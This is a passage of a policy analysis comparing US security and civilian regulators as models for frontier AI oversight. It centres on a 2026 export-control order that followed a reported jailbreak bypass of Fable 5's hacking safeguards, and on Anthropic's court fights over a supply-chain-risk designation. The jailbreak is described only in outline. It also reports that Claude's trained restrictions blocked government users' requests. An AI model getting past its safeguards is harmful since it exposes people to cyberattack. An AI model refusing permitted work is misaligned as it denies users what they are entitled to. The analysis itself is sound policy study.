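For 2013 the EPA told its regional offices to inspect at least 4% of facilities a year, with at least 30% of the visits going to high-risk sites, according to EPA (2015). At that rate an average facility would be inspected once every 25 years. Inspections later fell to 284 a year, according to a GAO audit cited by HSToday, a homeland-security news site. At that pace the EPA would need about 40 years to visit every site once. It made 133 inspections in the first nine months of fiscal 2024, according to its *National Enforcement and Compliance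 Initiative*. GAO's *Chemical Accident Prevention* (2022) found that the EPA did not consistently check how facilities were preparing for floods, wildfires and other natural hazards, although about 31% of facilities were in exposed areas.

On 17 April 2013, twelve days after GAO published its audit of the Homeland Security programme, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The EPA's accident rules covered the ammonia stored there but not the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The Homeland Security rules did cover ammonium nitrate, but the company had never filed the required form, so the department did not know about the depot. Having two agencies did not help, because neither was looking for what the other had missed.

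By 2023 the Homeland Security programme was doing well by these measures. It was inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, according to an official account in HSToday. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme's legal authority for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains. The authority expired on 28 July and enforcement stopped.

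CISA, which ran the programme by then, also had to stop checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist database. Over the programme's life, those checks had identified just over ten people with possible links to terrorism. Nobody can say whether any of them would have attacked a plant, so it is hard to know how much safety was lost.

The gap in inspections probably has more to do with funding, staffing and the number of sites than with either agency's mission. Homeland Security spent an average of more than $70 million a year on a few thousand sites, while the EPA had a few dozen inspectors for about four times as many sites. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so CAISI's 30 people could visit all of them several times a year if they had the right to enter. But these inspections would be harder than checking a fence or a valve, and a developer might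 change its models between visits.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

Pipeline security is a better test of how quickly an agency acts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Homeland Security agency that screens airline passengers, has been responsible for it since 2001. The TSA could issue emergency orders without public consultation, but for almost twenty years it relied on voluntary guidelines.

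GAO reported in December 2018 that the TSA's pipeline office had had between one and 14 staff since 2010. Operators decided for themselves which of their facilities were critical and therefore due for closer review. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had told the TSA that they had no critical facilities. Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity.

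On 7 May 2021 criminals locked some of Colonial's computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers across the south-east queued for petrol. The TSA announced its first binding order on 27 May. Operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name someone CISA could reach at any time, and compare their defences with the guidelines within 30 days. A second order in July, which the TSA did not publish, required specific protective measures.

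The TSA's speed caused problems. Operators complained that parts of the second order suited office computers better than the equipment that controls a pipeline. The TSA took until July 2022 to replace that order with a published version that set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. It did not propose a permanent rule and open it to public comment until November 2024.

The Transportation Department's pipeline-safety agency, a civilian regulator, had inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020, before the attack. It found that the company had not prepared properly to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand, a failing that later made the disruption worse. But the agency did not propose a penalty, of nearly $1 million, until May 2022. By contrast, the security agency had found little before the attack but acted quickly afterward.

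The TSA was able to respond in three weeks in large part because a law let it skip consultation. Congress could give a civilian AI regulator the same power, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come close. The TSA's conduct in the years before the attack is more worrying for AI, because it had the power to compel companies but preferred to ask for their voluntary cooperation.

### How a civilian regulator enforces a secret standard

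Nuclear power plants have to be able to defeat an attack of a certain strength, which the NRC calls the "design basis threat". The published rule describes attackers with military training who are willing to die and may have help from an employee. It also covers vehicle bombs, attacks by water and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. The system works like this:

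1. **Intelligence.** NRC staff study reports from the intelligence agencies and recommend what kind of attack a plant should be ready for.
2. **The standard.** The commissioners decide. They publish the outline and put the details in restricted documents.
3. **The plant.** Approved employees read the details and write a security plan, which the NRC reviews.
4. **The test.** At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get past the guards while NRC inspectors watch. The company has to fix any weakness they find.

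After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised its security standard for nuclear plants. It did this by direct order in April 2003, then made the standard a published rule in 2007 after public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued because the rule did not require plants to defend against aircraft. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. Outsiders could therefore argue about the most important choice in the standard, even though they could not read all of it.

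A civilian body can turn intelligence into a rule that companies know how to follow. Officials could do the same with the NSA's hacking threshold by publishing an outline and showing the details to approved staff at each developer. But the comparison with nuclear power has limits. Most of the details for power reactors are in a restricted category below formal classification, so employees can read them without the clearance that intelligence reports require. Also, knowing how many attackers to expect usually helps guards defend a plant, whereas a developer could use advance knowledge of a hacking test to cheat.

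Secrecy can also hide industry influence. GAO reported in March 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from the draft standard after plant owners objected. The auditors thought the process made it look as if the staff had considered what the industry found reasonable instead of what attackers were likely to use. They could identify the problem because they had access to the restricted papers. An AI regulator with secret standards would need an auditor with similar access to its documents.

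### What RAND could and could not compare

The broadest comparison is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It examines seven American systems for making private organisations protect data or equipment: the NRC's rules, the Homeland Security chemical programme, and rules for the electric grid, health records, payment cards, defence contractors and cloud services. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

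They concluded that a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. If one of these is weak, more organisations fail to comply. They found no single best design, and they found these weaknesses in every kind of body. The number of federal investigators of health-data breaches fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while the number of breaches rose. In the payment-card industry's private system, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure businesses received certificates. Homeland Security didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some companies told reviewers that it no longer applied to them.

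The electric grid is the closest match to the White House accord of September 2026. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the industry body itself asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress granted it in 2005, after almost 40 years of voluntary standards and two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

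RAND's strictest option for AI would require Congress to create an institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would inspect developers in person and test their systems by trying to break into them. Its standards would aim to stop foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging models. This option would put a civilian department in charge of even the problem on which the security agencies have their strongest case. Mitch and colleagues rate it "high" for both security and compliance, but those ratings are judgements. They say they could not establish which of the seven systems produces the best security, because so little information about results is public.

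Their study is also about protecting models from other people, whereas the incidents of summer 2026 involved the models' own actions. An inspector can compare a lock or a network setting with a written requirement, but AI testers have no agreed way to measure how safely an agent behaves in the real world, according to Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests and is joining the University of California, Berkeley. He told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example. A tester who did not follow every step would miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

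## The June 2026 export-control order against two AI models

Testers have no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026 senior American officials had to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak in about a day, and the resulting export-control order led Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline worldwide. The Commerce Department issued the order under security law, so Anthropic got almost none of the protections that people expect from a civilian regulator.

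### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so its case for selling Fable 5 depended on the safeguards.

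Officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations due to get Mythos, which officials approved, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over foreign access around the start of June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

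Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised it during a call about something else. A source in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

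Officials met at the White House on Friday morning. Around noon they asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and they reached him by phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. In three calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to matter much. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

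Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the evidence for the order and the conditions for lifting it. In their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), they also asked who in the administration would decide.

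Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, allowing it to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed barred. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the annex "at any time".

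He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an extra safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The safeguard also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The withdrawal was conditional. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models, although a single bypass had prompted the order. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other partners, but said it was still coordinating with the government on which of them could have it.

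### The legal mechanism

The order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes an immediate licence requirement on one named company without public rulemaking.

1. **The power to send the letter.** BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
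2. **The power over new technology.** The letter also cited section 4817 of the export-control statute, printed by FindLaw. This section lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
3. **The definition of an export.** Sending an item abroad is an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign.
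4. **The licence.** Anthropic could apply through a BIS website, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But section 744.22 tells officials to start from a presumption that they will refuse.

The first step fits Lutnick's order poorly because the rule concerns a short list of countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and British companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability partly supports the claim of risk, but the law firm found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. BIS has usually sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, according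 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

The second step raises a question of procedure, because Section 4817 applies to technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. He contrasted such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He may be right about the letter, but his answer doesn't explain when or how anyone identified the models as an emerging technology.

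### Why remote use may not be an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave those servers. So it is far from obvious that the company has exported the model.

BIS had long taken a narrow view of what counts as an export. It decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was a service outside the export rules (BIS 2014). Its 2014 opinion confirmed that letting customers use controlled software only in the cloud does not export that software to them, according to the lawyer DeButts (2014). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release". If using Fable 5 isn't a release either, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

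In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of American technology when it poses a serious risk (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. That is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

Commerce could argue that access to Fable 5 amounts to release because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggested, that an answer is itself controlled technology if someone needs it to build, for example, a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter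 named the models and did not mention particular answers.

The third reply is that the weights are clearly technology. That is the strongest legal ground, but it would have justified only keeping foreign employees away from the weights. Ordinary customers would have kept their access, and Anthropic might have lost some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

It is not clear that other laws would have worked better. The Biden administration had put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". The Treasury's sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a temporary category for models with specified abilities, so that every developer would know which abilities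 concerned the government. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the order, which Commerce withdrew a week later.

### Two accounts of how serious the bypass was

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

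Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night before, disputed nearly all of this. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had offered only spoken evidence. Thousands of hours of testing by the company, outside firms and the American and British governments had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a model.

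After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more detail, saying that several less capable models had found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

The public evidence favours Anthropic. The company is not neutral, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the comparison. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Sacks said he had assembled his account from conversations with people inside and outside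 government, and the government has published no test that supports his account.

Kessler told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such work was CAISI's job. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either CAISI concluded this after the order or officials gave more weight to something else.

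Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass. If the report is right, Anthropic spent part of the afternoon answering the wrong accusation. The suspicion would also explain why the order cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and why it covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

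### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

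OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits after CAISI tested the model. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington in case the testers had questions.

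### How a vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a civilian regulator, can also make a company deal with a dangerous product that customers already have. Carmakers start most recalls themselves, because the law requires them to report a safety defect within five working days of finding it. If a carmaker refuses, NHTSA investigates, publishes an initial decision, hears objections and only then issues an order.

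| | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Recall that NHTSA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A few hours of calls and a 90-minute deadline | An investigation, then a written initial decision |
| Evidence | Spoken; the letter gave no details | The manufacturer receives the information behind the decision |
| Hearing | None, apart from the calls | A public meeting at which the manufacturer, owners and others can argue |
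| Publication | None; Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it | A notice in the Federal Register |
| Time taken | One day from Jassy's warning | Usually months, sometimes years |
| The product meanwhile | Offline for every user | Owners can normally keep driving |
| Route to court | Narrow, because most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply | The government has to prove the defect to a federal judge if the manufacturer still refuses |

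The recall process would be far too slow for a model that really did give users dangerous hacking abilities. In 2015, NHTSA began investigating ARC Automotive's air-bag inflators because some had burst and thrown metal at people in the car, and it didn't reach an initial decision until 2023. Publishing the details of a car defect does little harm, but attackers could copy a published jailbreak.

But Commerce could have taken most of the missing steps without losing much time. It could have put its reasons in the letter, shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence and set a date for a hearing. Other civilian safety regulators take such steps in emergencies. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX three days after a second fatal crash and gave its reasons in a public order.

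Recalls also tend to repair a product instead of removing it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and fixed most of them with a software update while people kept driving them. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in a similar way, by adding a new safeguard on its servers. It already sent blocked requests to an older model, so it could perhaps have sent all security-related requests there for a few days and left Fable 5 running for everything else. An order requiring this would have dealt with the bypass with much less disruption.

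### Speed, precision and even-handedness

Officials defended the order as a last resort, saying they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Politico. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, later said the department had protected both security and America's lead in AI "in just two weeks."

There is a good argument for acting at once. The warning officials had on 12 June came from a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate, and the NSA had apparently found it credible. Anthropic's own statements implied that a public model with Mythos's full abilities would be dangerous. Officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but if the bypass had exposed those abilities, criminals could have used every extra day to find flaws in bank and hospital systems.

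This argument supports a short pause, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks while Commerce decided whether the order was justified. The main factual question was whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and testers could probably have answered it in a few days. Nobody had told Anthropic what it had to prove, and the order had no expiry date. The delay also hurt security, because the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software lost access to it for two weeks.

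The order was also poorly targeted. As written, it did not stop American criminals from using the bypass, but it barred French hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers from using the models. Export law restricts access by nationality, which makes sense for keeping technology from a foreign army but has little to do with whether someone plans to misuse a chatbot. The shutdown protected against domestic criminals only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

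It is harder to judge whether the government treated companies evenly. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things, stayed on sale. The four House members asked whether Commerce had tested every model against one standard, and no results of such tests are public. Jassy's warning had covered the whole industry, but only Anthropic received an order. However, Fable 5 was the first model of its class on general release, and the government restrained OpenAI's comparable model two weeks later. On 26 June, Mythos 5 was allowed to go to more than 100 institutions and GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, so OpenAI's terms were stricter in one respect.

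The consequences for the two companies were still very different. OpenAI postponed a wide launch by about 12 days after talks that had begun weeks earlier. Under threat of prosecution, Anthropic had to withdraw within hours a product it had already sold to a huge number of customers. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

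## What courts can review

Kessler's "tools" are hard to challenge in court. If a civilian regulator had ordered the June shutdown under ordinary law, a judge could have examined it much more fully.

### Orders under ordinary law

If a civilian regulator orders Larkspur, the imaginary developer, to withdraw a model for breaking a published safety rule, Larkspur can challenge the order in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court can review whether the regulator's evidence supports its reasons and whether Congress gave it the power to make the order.

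The leading case on the reasons an agency must give for its decisions is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). NHTSA had dropped a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It expected carmakers to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, so it doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that the decision was arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring air bags alone. The justices expected the agency to examine the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts led to its choice, but they did not say that air bags were the right answer.

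A judge who applied this test to the June order would have asked whether Commerce had compared Fable 5 with weaker models and why it had not tried a less drastic measure. Judges consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so the explanation Kessler offered Congress in July would have counted for little.

This kind of review is less demanding than it may sound. In another 1983 case, about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions on storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A regulator's forecast of what a new AI model might do would probably qualify for that deference. Even when a company wins, the judge usually sends the decision back to the agency, which can reach the same result with better reasons.

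Judges are stricter about whether an agency has the power it claims. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court ended judges' forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although Congress can still leave certain choices to the agency by law.

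*Loper Bright* creates a problem for civilian enforcers of AI safety, because they mostly rely on older laws written for other purposes. If the FTC argued that a badly supervised hacking test was an "unfair" business practice, it could not count on a judge to accept that reading. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would remove much of the uncertainty.

### Export controls and the Legion Legaltech suit

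Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on consultation and its chapter on judicial review. BIS must still offer a hearing before it fines a company. But a company that receives an "is informed" letter cannot use the Act to ask a judge whether the evidence supports BIS's reasons.

The company can still claim that the letter violated the Constitution, or that officials went plainly beyond their powers. The second claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend BIS's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel. Changji Esquel had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, not just that it had a better reading of an unclear provision.

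Legion Legaltech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, has to overcome this obstacle. An essay in Harvard Law Review reports that Legion disputed the claim that a foreigner's use of a model through the cloud "releases" it to them, and argued that the law protects models and their answers as informational materials. The essay adds that Anthropic could invoke the export rules' exemption for software that its maker has already distributed widely.

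I think Legion would have a good chance on the first argument if *Loper Bright* applied in full, because a judge would decide independently whether typing a question into Fable 5 counts as an export. Under the narrower test, Legion has to show that Commerce's reading was clearly forbidden, and Congress has never said anything that clear about remote access to AI models.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and public reporting does not make clear whether the suit is still pending. Judges normally dismiss a case as moot when there is no longer anything to stop. But courts sometimes continue a case if the government could easily repeat what it did, so Legion could argue that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. A dismissal would leave the legality of the June order undecided, so Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

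### Suing over an NSA label

The Administrative Procedure Act's exceptions for military and foreign-affairs functions don't generally stop a company from suing. The exception to court review covers only military authority exercised in the field in wartime or in occupied territory, so the NSA has no general immunity from the Act for decisions it makes at its headquarters.

Like most executive orders, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the head of CISA before labelling a model "covered". If the director skipped that step for Larkspur's model, Larkspur could not sue on that ground. The label alone also changes none of Larkspur's legal duties, so a judge would probably find no final decision to review.

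If the label drove customers away, Larkspur could claim that the government had damaged its reputation without a fair hearing. Courts would generally also require the company to show that it had lost a legal right or status, such as its eligibility for government contracts.

### Secret evidence and the *Ralls* case

Judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side, as they did in China Telecom's case. If the evidence is a classified test of an AI model, there might be nobody to tell the judge that the testers misconfigured the sandbox or that a cheaper model gives the same result.

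The government can also remove evidence from a case under the state-secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). After a bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the Air Force's accident report. The justices let the Air Force withhold the report without reading it themselves. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and hardly mentioned the secret equipment. If a security agency investigated an AI incident, the government could likewise withhold the agency's report from a hospital suing over harm the model had caused.

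*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) gives companies some protection. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. In September 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, and neither he nor CFIUS showed Ralls the evidence.

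Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review whether the procedure was fair, and found that it was not. The government should have told Ralls what action it was taking, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court could not review whether the wind farms endangered the Navy, and Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. Ralls settled in 2015 and sold the projects.

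The government argued that Ralls gave up its rights by buying the projects without asking for approval first. The court rejected that argument, and its ruling could help a developer that releases a model without going through a voluntary review.

Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so *Ralls* is probably the most useful precedent for a company that receives a letter like the one in June. Commerce gave Anthropic only spoken evidence and a 90-minute deadline. But judges often let the government act first and hear the company later when delay would be dangerous, and Anthropic had already faced that problem in another case.

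### Two designations of Anthropic

The fullest court test of a security decision against an AI developer came from a procurement dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The department wanted Anthropic to remove two of the company's own safety restrictions. No agency accused Anthropic of breaking a safety rule.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate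 it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Section 3252 of title 10 protects the Defense Department's supply chain and concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage "or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 of title 41 covers purchasing across the federal government and concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. A company has to challenge a section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

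| 2026 | California: section 3252 and the public orders | Washington: section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the measures, but delays her order for a week | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 3 June | | The department reconsiders and keeps the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic | |
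| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while its case continues if that party will probably win. AP (2026) reported that she thought the government's measures could "cripple Anthropic". Her order did not require the Defense Department to use Claude.

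Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to give Anthropic similar protection against the other designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges did not decide who was likely to win. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

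### The California judgment

By August the government had given Lin its complete written justification, a four-page memorandum. Officials wrote it after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged had already been taken. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it no longer trusted a company that criticised it in the press.

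Lin compared this reason with what officials had done. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the product he later called a danger, and the department kept negotiating for a contract after the designation. Lin concluded that officials had made the designation to punish Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Lin also found that they had denied the company a hearing beforehand, exceeded their authority under section 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

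*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that the judgment cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the orders of nine agencies. The Defense Department remained free to buy from someone else. Judge Lin refused to pause the judgment even briefly for an appeal, because the government had obeyed her March order for more than five months and could not identify any harm from it.

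The Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, criticised the judgment. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier can veto lawful operations. In his view, elected leaders and their officials should set the terms of war, and a supplier can create a risk without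 intending sabotage.

This is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, which Lin allowed it to do, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft parts maker from using Claude in its accounts department. Thayer's point about intent fits section 4713 better than section 3252, and a month later the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

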